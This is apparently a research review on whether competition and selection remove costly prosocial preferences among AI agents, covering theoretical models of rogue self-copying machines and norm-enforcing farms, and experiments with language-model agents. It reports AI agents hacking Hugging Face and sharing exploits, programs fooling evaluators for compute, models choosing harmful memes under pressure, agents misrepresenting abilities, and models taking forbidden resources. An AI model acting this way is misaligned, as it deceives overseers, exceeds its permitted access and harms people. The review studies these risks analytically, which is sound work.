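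The chess example is weak because a chess program is unaware that people are selecting it, whereas Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that are aware of being selected. An incident discussed in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) also complicates the claim that people do all the selecting. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents set up a message board, where they shared exploits and recruited each other. A later agent with the same task adopted an earlier one's findings, along with its mistaken idea of how the task would be scored.

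Nobody chose which of these ideas would spread, so this was not selective breeding. One of them was a wrong belief. The incident is evidence that AI agents can pass on traits without supervision, but not yet evidence of market selection, since the agents did not make full copies of themselves and no idea spread because it earned money.

### When buyers can't tell which machines serve them

People who control which machines run may still lose out if they can't see what the machines are programmed to do. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines turn electricity into output and wear out after one period. Each machine's software uses the first *h* units of output to make new machines with the same software, and turns any remainder into goods for people. Profit-maximising firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity each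 one gets, so they can always unplug one.

Suppose the economy has a fixed supply of electricity, and a quantity *H* of machines produces 4*H*/(1 + *H*) units of output. People can consume the most when *H* is 1. Output is then 2, of which 1 replaces the old machines and 1 goes to people. The ideal machine therefore makes one copy of itself (*h* = 1) and spends the rest of its electricity on goods.

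Now an error in copying the software produces a few machines with *h* = 1.05. If buyers can read the software, the price of these machines can fall to zero. A firm that runs one then earns nothing from the copies, so it has no reason to supply enough electricity for more than one copy. The rogue machines stay rare or disappear. Ely and Szentes show that if every type of machine sells for the same price, the rogues spread even though buyers can tell them apart.

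If buyers can't read the software, they have to pay the same for every machine, and a rogue gets as much electricity as an ordinary one. Each rogue makes 1.05 copies per generation, so the ratio of rogues to ordinary machines doubles about every 14 generations. The only outcome that resists such invasions is one in which machines make only machines. In the example, *H* is then 3 and output is 3, which is 50% more than before, but all of it goes into replacing the machines, so people consume nothing.

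The most surprising result is that rogue machines can multiply even when buyers can see almost everything. Suppose buyers get an estimate of how many copies the seller's machine made, which is never off by more than 0.1, and large errors are rarer than small ones. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their estimates fall between 0.9 and 1.1, and buyers have no reason to suspect a machine in that range. At worst, they scrap everything outside it. If the errors follow a triangular distribution, a rogue that makes 1.01 copies gets an estimate above 1.1 only 0.5% of the time, so it still leaves an average of at least 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 copies that buyers treat as normal. A rogue that makes 1.1 copies exceeds the limit half the time and may leave only 0.55.

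The gain from cheating is proportional to the number of extra copies, while the chance of getting caught is proportional to the square of that number, so a small enough amount of cheating always brings a net gain. Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome without consumption is the only stable one unless the estimates are perfect. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient.

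More accurate estimates do slow the spread of rogues, however. If estimates are never off by more than 0.01, the rogue that does best against such strict buyers makes 1.0001 copies and gains only 0.005% per generation. The ratio of rogues to ordinary machines then takes about 14,000 generations to double, compared with 140 in the example above. At one generation a month, that is more than a thousand years.

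The proof also assumes that large errors become gradually rarer up to the limit. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a rogue with 1.01 copies would be measured above 1.1 in 5% of cases, and buyers could stop it by scrapping everything above that level. The assumption is reasonable, since errors in most real measurements probably taper off, but it means that how errors are distributed can matter more than their size.

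The machines that serve people vanish because they make fewer copies of themselves than the rogue machines do. Lower profit is not the cause, since with free entry firms make zero profit both before and after the rogues take over. Prices would prevent the takeover if buyers knew what they were buying. In complete markets, a trader with accurate beliefs could get rich by betting against mistaken buyers, but here every buyer is equally uninformed.

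### Farms that have to trade

Ely and Szentes leave people in charge of the electricity, but Chassang removes all human control and asks whether AI agents could keep each other generous. In his model, some AI agents grow barley and others grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each farm meets a random farm that grows the other crop, and if both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer. A farm sends a fraction *s* of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Farms close at a constant rate, and surviving farms take over the vacancies in proportion to what they invest. A new farm inherits its parent's *constitution*, the written principles that guide an agent's decisions.

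Call the average amount that a type of farm invests its fitness, *f*. This is (1 − *s*) times the fraction of partners with whom it manages to trade. If *f̄* is the average fitness of all farms, the type's share of the population grows at the rate

(*f* − *f̄*) / *f̄*.

This is the *replicator equation*. A type that invests more than average becomes more common, and one that invests less becomes rarer.

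A preference for sending beer to humans is purely non-profit, since humans give nothing back. Suppose every farm sends them half its beer and trades with anyone, until 1% of farms turn selfish and keep everything. A selfish farm invests 1 unit and a generous one 0.5. Under the replicator equation, selfish farms make up half the population after about 5 generations and 99% after about 14. A generation is the time it takes for as many farms to close as there are in the population.

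### Why a chain of rules comes apart

Generous farms could act as enforcers by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. A single selfish farm among enforcers would make no beer. But a lenient farm, which shares and still trades with everyone, does just as well as an enforcer because nobody checks whether it enforces, so selection doesn't remove it. Once a few selfish farms exist, lenient farms do slightly better than enforcers because they don't turn partners away. When more than half of all farms are lenient, a selfish farm can trade with more than half of its partners, so it invests more than 0.5 and starts to spread.

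Enforcers could add a rule against trading with lenient farms, but nobody would check whether farms followed that rule, so farms could drop it without being penalized. Chassang proves that the same problem arises however many rules are added, because no farm requires others to follow the last one, and a farm without it never does worse.

His solution is a rule that refers to itself. A *norm enforcer* shares its beer and refuses to trade with any farm that lacks any of its rules, including this rule of refusal. No rule is left unenforced, because a farm that weakens any part of the constitution loses all its trade with norm enforcers.

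If a fraction *x* of farms is selfish and the rest are norm enforcers, each type can trade only with its own kind. A norm enforcer then invests (1 − *s*)(1 − *x*) on average and a selfish farm invests *x*. The two are equal when

*x* = (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*),

which is one third if farms share half their beer. With 30% selfish farms, norm enforcers invest 0.35 and selfish farms 0.30, so the selfish ones die out. With 35%, the figures are 0.325 and 0.35, and the norm enforcers die out. A population of norm enforcers is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that it returns to its former state after a small number of different farms enter.

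So a very expensive preference can survive in competition with agents who don't have it. The right to refuse protects it, as in the equilibrium where people refuse to play with anyone who lacks a restricted AI agent. But the preference doesn't have to be generous to be protected. A population of selfish farms is also evolutionarily stable, and a self-referring rule to keep all the beer would be even safer, since its followers' share of the population would fall only if outsiders made up more than half of it.

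### What happens after many mutations

Evolutionary stability tests whether a population can resist one small invasion, but real populations face one after another. Suppose there are ten farms, each either selfish or a norm enforcer. One farm closes at a time, and mutations are very rare and equally likely in either direction. If farms share half their beer, a lone selfish farm among nine norm enforcers has to multiply to four by luck before selection helps it, and its type takes over the population 2.6% of the time. A lone norm enforcer among nine selfish farms has to multiply to seven by luck, and its type takes over about once in 20,000 attempts.

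The second probability is 1/512 of the first. Over a very long time, the population therefore consists of norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time and of selfish farms otherwise. For *N* farms, Chassang's formula for the norm enforcers' long-run share is

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)).

The result is very sensitive to how much the preference costs and how many farms there are.

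| Share of beer sent to humans | Norm enforcers lose ground if selfish farms exceed | Norm enforcers' long-run share with 10 farms | With 100 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 48% | 27% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.2% | practically zero |

The last column makes the prospects of norm enforcers look worse than they are. With 100 farms that share half their beer, a single selfish mutant takes over about four times in 10^18. If mutations are rare and independent, norm enforcers who start in the majority could stay there for an extremely long time. The danger is a change that affects many farms at once. AI agents that run on the same model might all change their behaviour after an update, and an update that turned 35 of the 100 farms selfish would be enough to give selfish farms the advantage.

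### Generosity only in the majority

Norm enforcers do worst when they are rare, because they then refuse nearly every partner and give away half of the little beer they make. Chassang's *pragmatic* norm enforcers avoid both problems by trading with everyone and sharing nothing while they are in the minority. Once they are common enough, they trade only with each other, and above a higher threshold they also start to share.

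In one of Chassang's calculations, a pragmatist invests at least as much as a selfish farm whatever the population mix. Pragmatists begin trading only with each other when they reach 50% of the population, start sharing their beer at 85% and share half of it from 95%. At 40%, both kinds of farm invest 1 unit. At 60%, the pragmatist invests 0.6 and the selfish farm 0.4, because each trades only with its own kind. At 96%, the pragmatist gives away half its beer but still invests 0.48, while the selfish farm finds a partner only 4% of the time.

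Chassang proves that if pragmatists don't start sharing too early, the population consists entirely of pragmatists at least half the time when mutations are rare. If they eventually share half their beer, this guarantee requires them to wait to start sharing until they make up at least two thirds of the population. With the thresholds above and ten farms, his formulas show that the population is all pragmatists about 99% of the time. A lone pragmatist takes over a selfish population 14% of the time, and a lone selfish farm takes over a pragmatic one about 0.15% of the time.

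The 99% figure is weaker evidence that non-profit preferences can survive than it seems. A pragmatist in the minority gives up nothing, so its survival doesn't show that a preference can survive when acting on it requires a sacrifice. It resembles the factory owner who employs children when times are hard and stops once she can afford to, except that the pragmatist waits for more pragmatist farms instead of more income. Humans get no beer until pragmatists make up 85% of farms. Above that level, though, pragmatists do make a sacrifice and still keep selfish farms out.

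### What the farms need to know about each other

These enforcement results all assume that farms can read each other's constitutions. An impostor that displayed a norm enforcer's constitution but kept all its beer would invest twice as much as its trading partners, and would spread just as farms that keep all their beer do among farms that trade with anyone. Chassang notes that Anthropic has published much about the constitution of its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check whether Claude applies it to every important decision.

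Farms could instead judge partners by their past behaviour. This would work for ordinary norm enforcers, who always share. It would be harder for pragmatists, because when they pass 50% of the population and have to recognise each other, none of them has yet shared any beer.

Enforcement also requires production to stay decentralised. A refusal to trade hurts a selfish farm because it grows only one of the two crops. If it could grow both, it could ignore the norm enforcers and invest twice as much as they do. Chassang accepts that enforcement can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated and integrated. He is less worried about a few companies supplying most of the language models, since many separate agents can run on the same model. Those agents can still trade separately, but sharing a model makes simultaneous mutations more likely.

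The long-run results also assume that selfish farms turn generous as often as generous farms turn selfish. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many ways to weaken a principle but few ways to rediscover it exactly. In his simulations with language models, sharing declined over time even among pragmatists.

Without this assumption, the pragmatists' long-run share can be lower. In the ten-farm example, it falls from 99% to 90% if pragmatists lose their constitution ten times as often as selfish farms acquire it, and to 49% if they lose it a hundred times as often. If selfish farms never acquire the constitution, the pragmatists eventually vanish.

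### AI systems that design their successors

Chassang's formulas treat mutations as accidents, but an AI system that helps build its successor may change it on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models evolution as a tree that branches in only one direction. Each program designs its successors, which may have little in common with it, and no program appears twice. People decide only how much computing power each program gets to produce successors, and that amount is the program's fitness.

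In the long run, a program's own fitness matters less than how well it designs its successors. Suppose one program has a fitness of 1.5 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have 1.2. The second program's descendants outnumber the first's from the fourth generation on, and after 30 generations there are about 130 times as many. Harris calls this long-run growth factor the *lineage exponent*. It plays roughly the same role for AI designs as the product of patience and returns does for the owners of firms. A program that gave away some of its computing power could still end up with more descendants than its rivals if it designed better successors.

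Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. It can fall to zero if each program designs a single successor that is a little worse than itself. Harris therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, say 1%, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies of the best designs then accumulate and can't deteriorate. Harris proves that nearly the whole population ends up with a fitness close to the highest that any program in the tree can reach.

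Under these assumptions, a preference disappears if it keeps a program's fitness below the maximum by some fixed amount. This supports the claim that competitive markets eliminate agents with non-profit preferences. But people set the fitness in this model, so if they reward programs for serving them, serving them doesn't lower a program's fitness.

People may give more computing power to a program that deceives them than to one that deserves more. Suppose an honest program deserves 11 units and gets them, while another deserves 10 but fools its evaluators into granting 12. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution selects for deception as well as capability. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

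Harris's model is a problem for Boudry and Friederich's argument, because people in it have complete control over reproduction and still breed deceivers. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system would deceive its breeders only if it were already selfish. But a program in this model can deceive them without wanting anything, as long as its designs look better than they are. Boudry also argues that developers retrain models they catch misbehaving. Retraining does select against deception that developers can detect, but it leaves the kind they miss, as with the machines that made 1.01 copies.

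Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, so his programs can't refuse to trade with each other as norm enforcers do. Locked copies could in principle help norm enforcers by making their constitution harder to lose. But with ten farms that share half their beer, norm enforcers would hold half of the long-run distribution only if selfish farms acquired the constitution 512 times as often as norm enforcers lost it.

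## Market experiments with language-model agents

Chassang's formulas predict that norm enforcers outlast simple altruists and that pragmatists outlast both. The formulas assume that farms follow their rules exactly, but a language model may misread, weaken or drop a rule. Chassang therefore also ran the farming economy with a language model managing every farm.

### Farms run by a language model

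Each simulation starts with 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and lasts 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes every decision for a farm after reading that farm's constitution, a list of up to ten short rules. In each round, the farm chooses a seed to plant, sees the constitution of a random partner, and decides whether to trade. It also decides how much of its beer to send to humans. Then 40 farms close, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacancies, as in the formulas.

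All the farms in a simulation start with the same constitution. Altruists have rules to send humans at least half of their beer and to avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers have the same rules and also refuse partners who don't promise humans at least 40%. Norm enforcers add a rule to refuse partners who aren't equally selective. Pragmatists send half of their beer if their partner has promised to share and 30% otherwise, and they relax their trading rules whenever farms sent humans less than 40% on average in the previous round. Chassang ran each version ten times.

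| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatist | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The ranking by share matches the theory, although the gap between enforcers and norm enforcers could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Norm enforcers deliver hardly any more beer than ordinary enforcers because they turn away so many partners that a quarter of all trades fail. Ten runs of each version with Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, produced the same ranking, with shares of 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%.

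Sharing declined in every version. In the last 20 rounds, populations that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers sent humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatists shared more throughout, but their sharing declined too. Promises to humans grew weaker or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grow best, though most constitutions didn't become purely selfish. Farms also kept refusing partners, a form of enforcement meant to protect sharing, after they had mostly stopped sharing themselves.

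### Rewriting and selection at the same time

Market selection could explain this decline, since farms that keep their beer win more new farms, but the model also rewrites the farms' constitutions each round. At the end of a round, each farm has a 25% chance that the model will overwrite a random one of its ten rule slots with a new rule based only on that round's events. The model then revises every farm's whole constitution. A constitution is also a farm's only memory, so facts about seeds and promises to humans have to share its limited space.

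A rough calculation shows how much random overwriting could reduce sharing without any selection. A farm's sharing rule has a 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5% chance of disappearing in each round. Suppose new farms copied existing farms at random, and each farm shared half its beer until it lost the rule and none afterwards. Humans would then get about 18% of the beer over the 100 rounds and 5% in the last 20. The actual figures for altruists were 13.9% and about 6%.

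Selection alone could also have caused a collapse. Under the replicator equation, selfish farms take over in 14 generations, or only about 35 rounds at this rate of turnover.

The differences between constitutions are harder to explain by random overwriting, which affects any given rule equally often in all of them. Selection may explain them, because selfish farms gain less when partners refuse to trade. Repetition may also contribute, since altruists have one rule that mentions sharing with humans, enforcers and norm enforcers have two, and pragmatists have three. A farm that loses one of these rules may still have another that prompts the model to share.

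Chassang also tried a version in which the model overwrites only slots already in use, which puts short constitutions at greater risk. In a single run of each version with gpt-5-mini, altruists shared 19% instead of 16%, while norm enforcers shared 26% instead of 30%. Single runs can't settle the question. Settling it would take a set of runs in which new farms copy random parents and another with selection but no rewriting, and Chassang reports neither. His simulations are good evidence that a costly preference can fade in a population of AI agents, but much weaker evidence that competition removes it.

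### One market fines errors, another charges for words

In an early study, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a donation game over ten generations. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, but the design couldn't separate the effect of selection from that of a bias in how newcomers wrote their strategies.

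Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, solved this problem by adding a version without selection. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents answer one arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions the model reads before each question. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

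In one market, an agent pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there is no fine for errors, but the agent pays 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Agents with a negative balance leave the market. A new agent replaces each one and gets a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the version without selection, two random agents leave in each round, and their replacements get reworded copies of random prompts.

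| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. The agents don't know the payment rules, get no feedback and remember nothing, so they can't change their behaviour to avoid bankruptcy. The two markets therefore show selection without erosion.

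The original agents lose money at about the same rate in both markets. An agent that gets 37% of its answers right loses an average of 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units per round in the first market, and an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 in the second. Each goes bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, an agent has to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write at most 100 tokens in the second. By the end, prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "Silence is mandatory" in the second.

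Selection was harsher in the market where tokens cost money. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. But after 25 rounds the average agent still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units per round, so the market had not finished adapting.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even without selection. A likely reason is that the model tends to add detail when it rewords a short prompt, and more detailed instructions make agents show more of their working. With only ten runs, the rise could also be chance. If it is real, selection accounts for only about half of the 57-point rise in the market that fines errors. In the market that charges for tokens, selection pushed accuracy down even though rewording pushed it up. The model may introduce a similar bias, in either direction, when it rewrites the rules of Chassang's farms.

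### Are wrong answers wrong beliefs?

The experiment seems to suggest that markets spare agents with wrong beliefs only when their errors cost them nothing. Selection eliminated most errors when agents had to pay for them, but favoured errors when buyers paid the same for every answer. This agrees with the theorems on traders, in which a mistaken trader loses wealth only if someone can bet against the mistake.

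However, arithmetic accuracy is an imperfect measure of correct beliefs. All the agents run on the same model, so they have the same knowledge. An agent that answers without working through the sum is guessing, and it would probably do better with a different prompt. The trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a settled belief that guides all his bets, whereas an agent never has to decide how much to stake on its wrong answer.

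The experimenters also set the penalty for an error. In complete markets, mistaken traders lose money to better-informed ones, so no one has to set a penalty. A closer test of the theorems would be to give agents different beliefs about the odds of an event and let them bet against each other.

The market that charges for tokens can equally be read as a test of preferences. Following an instruction to work carefully is expensive in this market, and buyers don't pay extra for the care. An agent might follow the instruction because it values accuracy for its own sake, or because it wrongly believes that customers reward accuracy. Selection would affect both agents equally, as it did the prejudiced employer and the mistaken one, who each earned $42 a day. The fall to 10% is therefore evidence that markets eliminate expensive habits that no one pays for, whatever the agent's reason for them.

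### Agents that abandon restraint under pressure

In most other experiments, the agents stay the same and the researchers change the pressure on them. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten language models choose internet memes to post in a simulated online community, where popular posts earn karma points. Some memes were harmful, for instance because they contained slurs or called for violence. In the high-pressure version, the researchers told the models that they had to reach a target to stay in the simulation.

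All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The change appeared in the first round and didn't grow afterwards, so the models weren't learning from losses. They also mentioned the harm less often when explaining their choices. GPT-5.1 raised some concern about every harmful meme it chose without pressure, but about only 43% of those it chose under pressure.

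This is erosion, because no model gained or lost market share by being copied or replaced. Restraint was profitable, so the models weren't abandoning a preference that reduced their earnings. Harmful memes sometimes earned a lot of karma, but moderators removed 30% of them, and their expected value was always lower than that of the best alternative. The models knew about the risk of removal but not the exact figures. They apparently gave up their restraint because they wrongly believed that harmful posts would earn more.

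In a tournament between the ten models, the three that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. The two Gemma models, which chose harmful memes about 90% of the time, came last. This gap may partly reflect ability, since the winners included some of the strongest models and the Gemma models are fairly small. But Sakib and colleagues calculate that nine of the ten would have earned more by replacing their harmful memes with good harmless ones. If people copied the models that succeeded in this market, selection would favour models that make fewer harmful choices, even as competitive pressure pushed models to make more of them.

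Removing posts didn't seem to deter models from choosing harmful memes. They chose one 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. If these figures pool all the models, they exaggerate the effect of removals, because the two models that chose harmful memes most often also had the most posts removed. Those two would account for a large share of the choices made after a removal even if no model reacted to removals.

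The three models that Sakib and colleagues tested chose harmful memes even more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves, by 9 points on average, so fear of elimination may not be the only cause of such choices.

Older models also varied a lot in how they responded to pressure. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave 11 models the option of taking a forbidden resource that humans needed. Scarcity made many of them behave less ethically, but some remained ethical. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), o3-mini and some other models were selfish by default but became more altruistic after reading about social norms on a message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models served the common good from the start, even when doing so left them worse off.

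Training can change a model's behaviour more permanently than a prompt can. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, El and Zou found in 2025 that models tuned to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result.

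In both cases, competition rewards the harmful behaviour, unlike in MemeEconomy. But it works by changing an existing model or agent, so an honest rival that did not change might still survive. The results suggest that honesty can be a competitive disadvantage, but they do not measure how quickly an honest agent would lose its share.

### Donors that run out of energy

Generosity can make an agent shut down sooner even when it has no selfish rivals. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated economy in which five agents, each running on a different small model, interact for 30 rounds. The agents earn energy by answering exam questions and use it for every token they write, and larger models use more per token. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

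Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated, and those on the three smallest models stayed active in every round. When told to maximise the whole group's energy, the agent running on Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations. Its average active time fell from 30 rounds to 23.8, and it shut down in two of the five runs.

The donations raised the combined active time of all five agents only from 109 rounds to 112, out of a possible 150. Almost all of them went to the two largest models, which each stayed active about five rounds longer but earned less than half a unit of energy for each unit they used. The donor gave up its own survival to support them. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for large models, no agent shut down or donated.

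The experiment measures the cost of generosity, but it can't test whether selection removes generosity, because all five agents always have the same goal and no agent multiplies. A selfish agent in the cooperative group could have accepted donations without making any, and might have done best of all.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, found that donations depend on whether any agent needs them. They ran worlds with six initially identical agents that could transfer energy to each other. In four worlds where agents could run out of energy, there were 12 transfers that kept a recipient going, compared with none in four matching worlds where the balance was only a displayed number.

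### Fair sellers in markets of their own

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) measured what sellers earn when they care about their customers. Their markets are for *credence goods*, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers compete for four buyers over 16 rounds, and GPT-5.1 plays all eight roles. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. The buyer gains 10 if the treatment works.

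Sellers told to maximise their own payoff and sellers with no stated goal nearly always planned to give the cheap treatment, even for big problems. Sellers told to care about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller, rarely did. The table shows the average profit per seller per round. In some markets, buyers can verify which treatment they got, so a seller can't charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. In some, they can also recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

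| Sellers' goal | Not verifiable, anonymous | Not verifiable, recognisable | Verifiable, anonymous | Verifiable, recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| None stated | 2.04 | 2.17 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Joint payoff | −0.82 | −1.06 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

When buyers can't verify the treatment, caring about customers costs sellers money, and sellers who maximise the joint payoff make losses that would eventually bankrupt them. Fair sellers earn more than any others when buyers can verify it. This resembles the theory of norm enforcers, in which a generous preference survives only if others can check for it, but the reason is different. GPT-5.1 buyers chose mainly by price and didn't punish cheats, and selfish sellers competed away their own profits.

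All sellers in a market had the same goal, so fair sellers never faced a selfish rival. With verifiable treatments and anonymous sellers, selfish sellers charged 2.67 on average and fair ones 5.80. A buyer who considered the quality of the treatment would prefer the fair seller, whose full treatment would leave him 10 − 5.80 = 4.20 on average, compared with 5 − 2.67 = 2.33 for the selfish seller's cheap treatment. But buyers who look mainly at price might choose the selfish seller, so the fair sellers' advantage could disappear in a mixed market.

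Erlei and Meub also mention a 2025 experiment by Erlei in which people with different preferences did compete as sellers. Sellers who cared about others could outcompete selfish ones by delegating their choices to a language model whose goal buyers could see. The buyers were also human, so the experiment doesn't show how AI buyers would respond. The result fits the earlier finding that sellers can earn back the cost of their preferences when buyers can see those preferences.

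### The missing test of a costly minority

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) comes closest to putting a minority with unusual preferences among profit-seeking AI agents. In its simulation, five firms sell the same product for up to 365 days. The researchers tell none, one, three or all five never to sell below cost, whatever their competitors do.

Without any firms that refused to sell at a loss, when each buyer compared three sellers, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, typically after undercutting each other. None of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. With three firms that refused to sell at a loss, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still failed. When each buyer saw only one seller, three such firms were enough to reduce bankruptcies to 20% or less with all three models.

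These figures combine both types of firm, so we can't tell from them which type lasted longer. Karten and colleagues report the two types separately in a later experiment, in which they trained a small model to keep prices stable. The firms that refused to sell at a loss survived 84–99% of the time. The survival rate of ordinary firms rose from zero to 68%, because their rivals no longer pushed the price down.

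But refusing to sell at a loss isn't clearly a costly preference. A firm that sells six units a day, pays $1 for each and has daily overheads of $2 needs a price of at least $1.33 to break even before tax. A profit maximiser would often refuse to go below that too. It might accept a loss only if it expected to drive out its rivals and raise the price later, as some of the surviving firms did.

None of these studies puts a minority with a clearly costly preference in a market with profit-seeking AI agents and tracks the minority's share of wealth. Chassang's farms all start alike, and in the credence-goods markets and the Energy Society, all agents within a group have the same goal. The experiments are also small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations with language models often involve just two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

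Chassang's simulation would need only a few changes to run the missing test. It could start with 10 norm enforcers and 90 farms that keep all their beer, and prevent the model from rewriting any farm's constitution. A second set of runs, in which new farms copy random parents, would show how much of any decline in enforcers was due to luck. Repeating both sets with different levels of sharing would show how the preference's survival depends on the amount of beer farms give up for it.

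## How large a cost a minority can bear against AI competitors

Nobody has run such a test with AI farms, so estimates of how much a minority could afford have to come from selection theory. These estimates depend on both how much the minority pays for its preference and how it pays.

### Three ways to pay

Suppose a family has $1 million in a fund that earns 5% a year, and it spends $30,000 a year and reinvests the rest. Like the generous firm owners, the family can give $10,000 of the $30,000 to strangers and live on the other $20,000 without slowing the growth of its wealth. The only limit on such gifts is how much the family is willing to go without.

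The family could instead move its money into a company that pays workers above the market rate, which lowers the return from 5% to 4%. This loss recurs every year, so if the family reinvests the same fraction as before, after a century it has about 38% of what it would otherwise have had.

The group could instead invest exactly as its most ruthless competitors do, and help strangers only after growth ends, when nobody can outgrow it. In an earlier example, a cost of 1% of the growth factor per period cut a group's share of wealth from 10% to 0.07% in 500 periods. A group that matched its rivals for those 500 periods would still have its 10%, and could then spend all of it on its preference.

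Many preferences can't be postponed that long. Waiting suits people who care about what their wealth is finally used for, but an owner who cares about how it is earned, and so objects to child labour, has to refuse to use it every day. Someone who wants to feed today's hungry people can't wait a century either.

### The break-even cost

The size of the cost matters most when a minority pays out of returns. In the theorem on firms, an owner keeps pace with a rival if her discount factor times her gross return equals the rival's. Let everyone earn the same gross return *R* before the minority pays for its preference, which costs a fraction *c* of *R*. The minority keeps its share if

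β_minority × (1 − *c*) × *R* = β_rivals × *R*,

which gives

*c* = 1 − β_rivals / β_minority.

The table shows this break-even cost as a percentage of the gross return.

| Rivals' discount factor | Minority has 0.97 | Minority has 0.99 | Minority has 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.97 | 0 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.99 | Loses share even at no cost | 0 | 1.0% |

A minority whose cost exceeds the limit loses its share gradually. With discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95 and a cost of 3%, its wealth takes about 72 periods to halve relative to its rivals' wealth.

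The percentages apply to the gross return, so the fraction of profit they represent depends on the rate of return. With a 5% return, as in the earlier example of two firms, 2.1% of the gross return is more than two fifths of the profit. With a 50% return, it is about 6%. In a fast-growing economy, the same advantage in patience therefore offsets the loss of a much smaller share of profit.

People cannot achieve the figures in the last column. With logarithmic welfare, an owner with a discount factor of 1 reinvests everything and consumes nothing. Against rivals who reinvest 99%, a minority can use only 1% of its gross return for living expenses and its preference combined. The family with $1 million would have $10,500 a year for both.

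### What changes when the rivals are AI agents

AI agents might have higher discount factors than people because they need to consume little. The electricity and chips they use are costs of production rather than consumption, and a program has no other needs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), an AI system that does not help people puts all its resources into replicating itself. This is an assumption about future agents, but the profits of today's agents go to companies and people, who spend part of them.

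Designers might also make agents patient, although Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that language models lack stable preferences that designers can steer. A discount factor of 0.99 is possible, but no one has shown that an agent would keep to it for decades. An agent's owners may also want their dividends sooner.

It is partly established that AI agents can be copied quickly. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But it is still an assumption that profit decides which agents get copied, and Chassang and Pilgrim et al. both built that assumption into their simulations.

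If profit does determine which agents survive, copying speeds up selection because agents can reinvest more often. If owners are equally patient, a cost of 1% per reinvestment halves the minority's wealth relative to its competitors' after 69 reinvestments. That takes 69 years if owners reinvest yearly, but less than six if they reinvest monthly.

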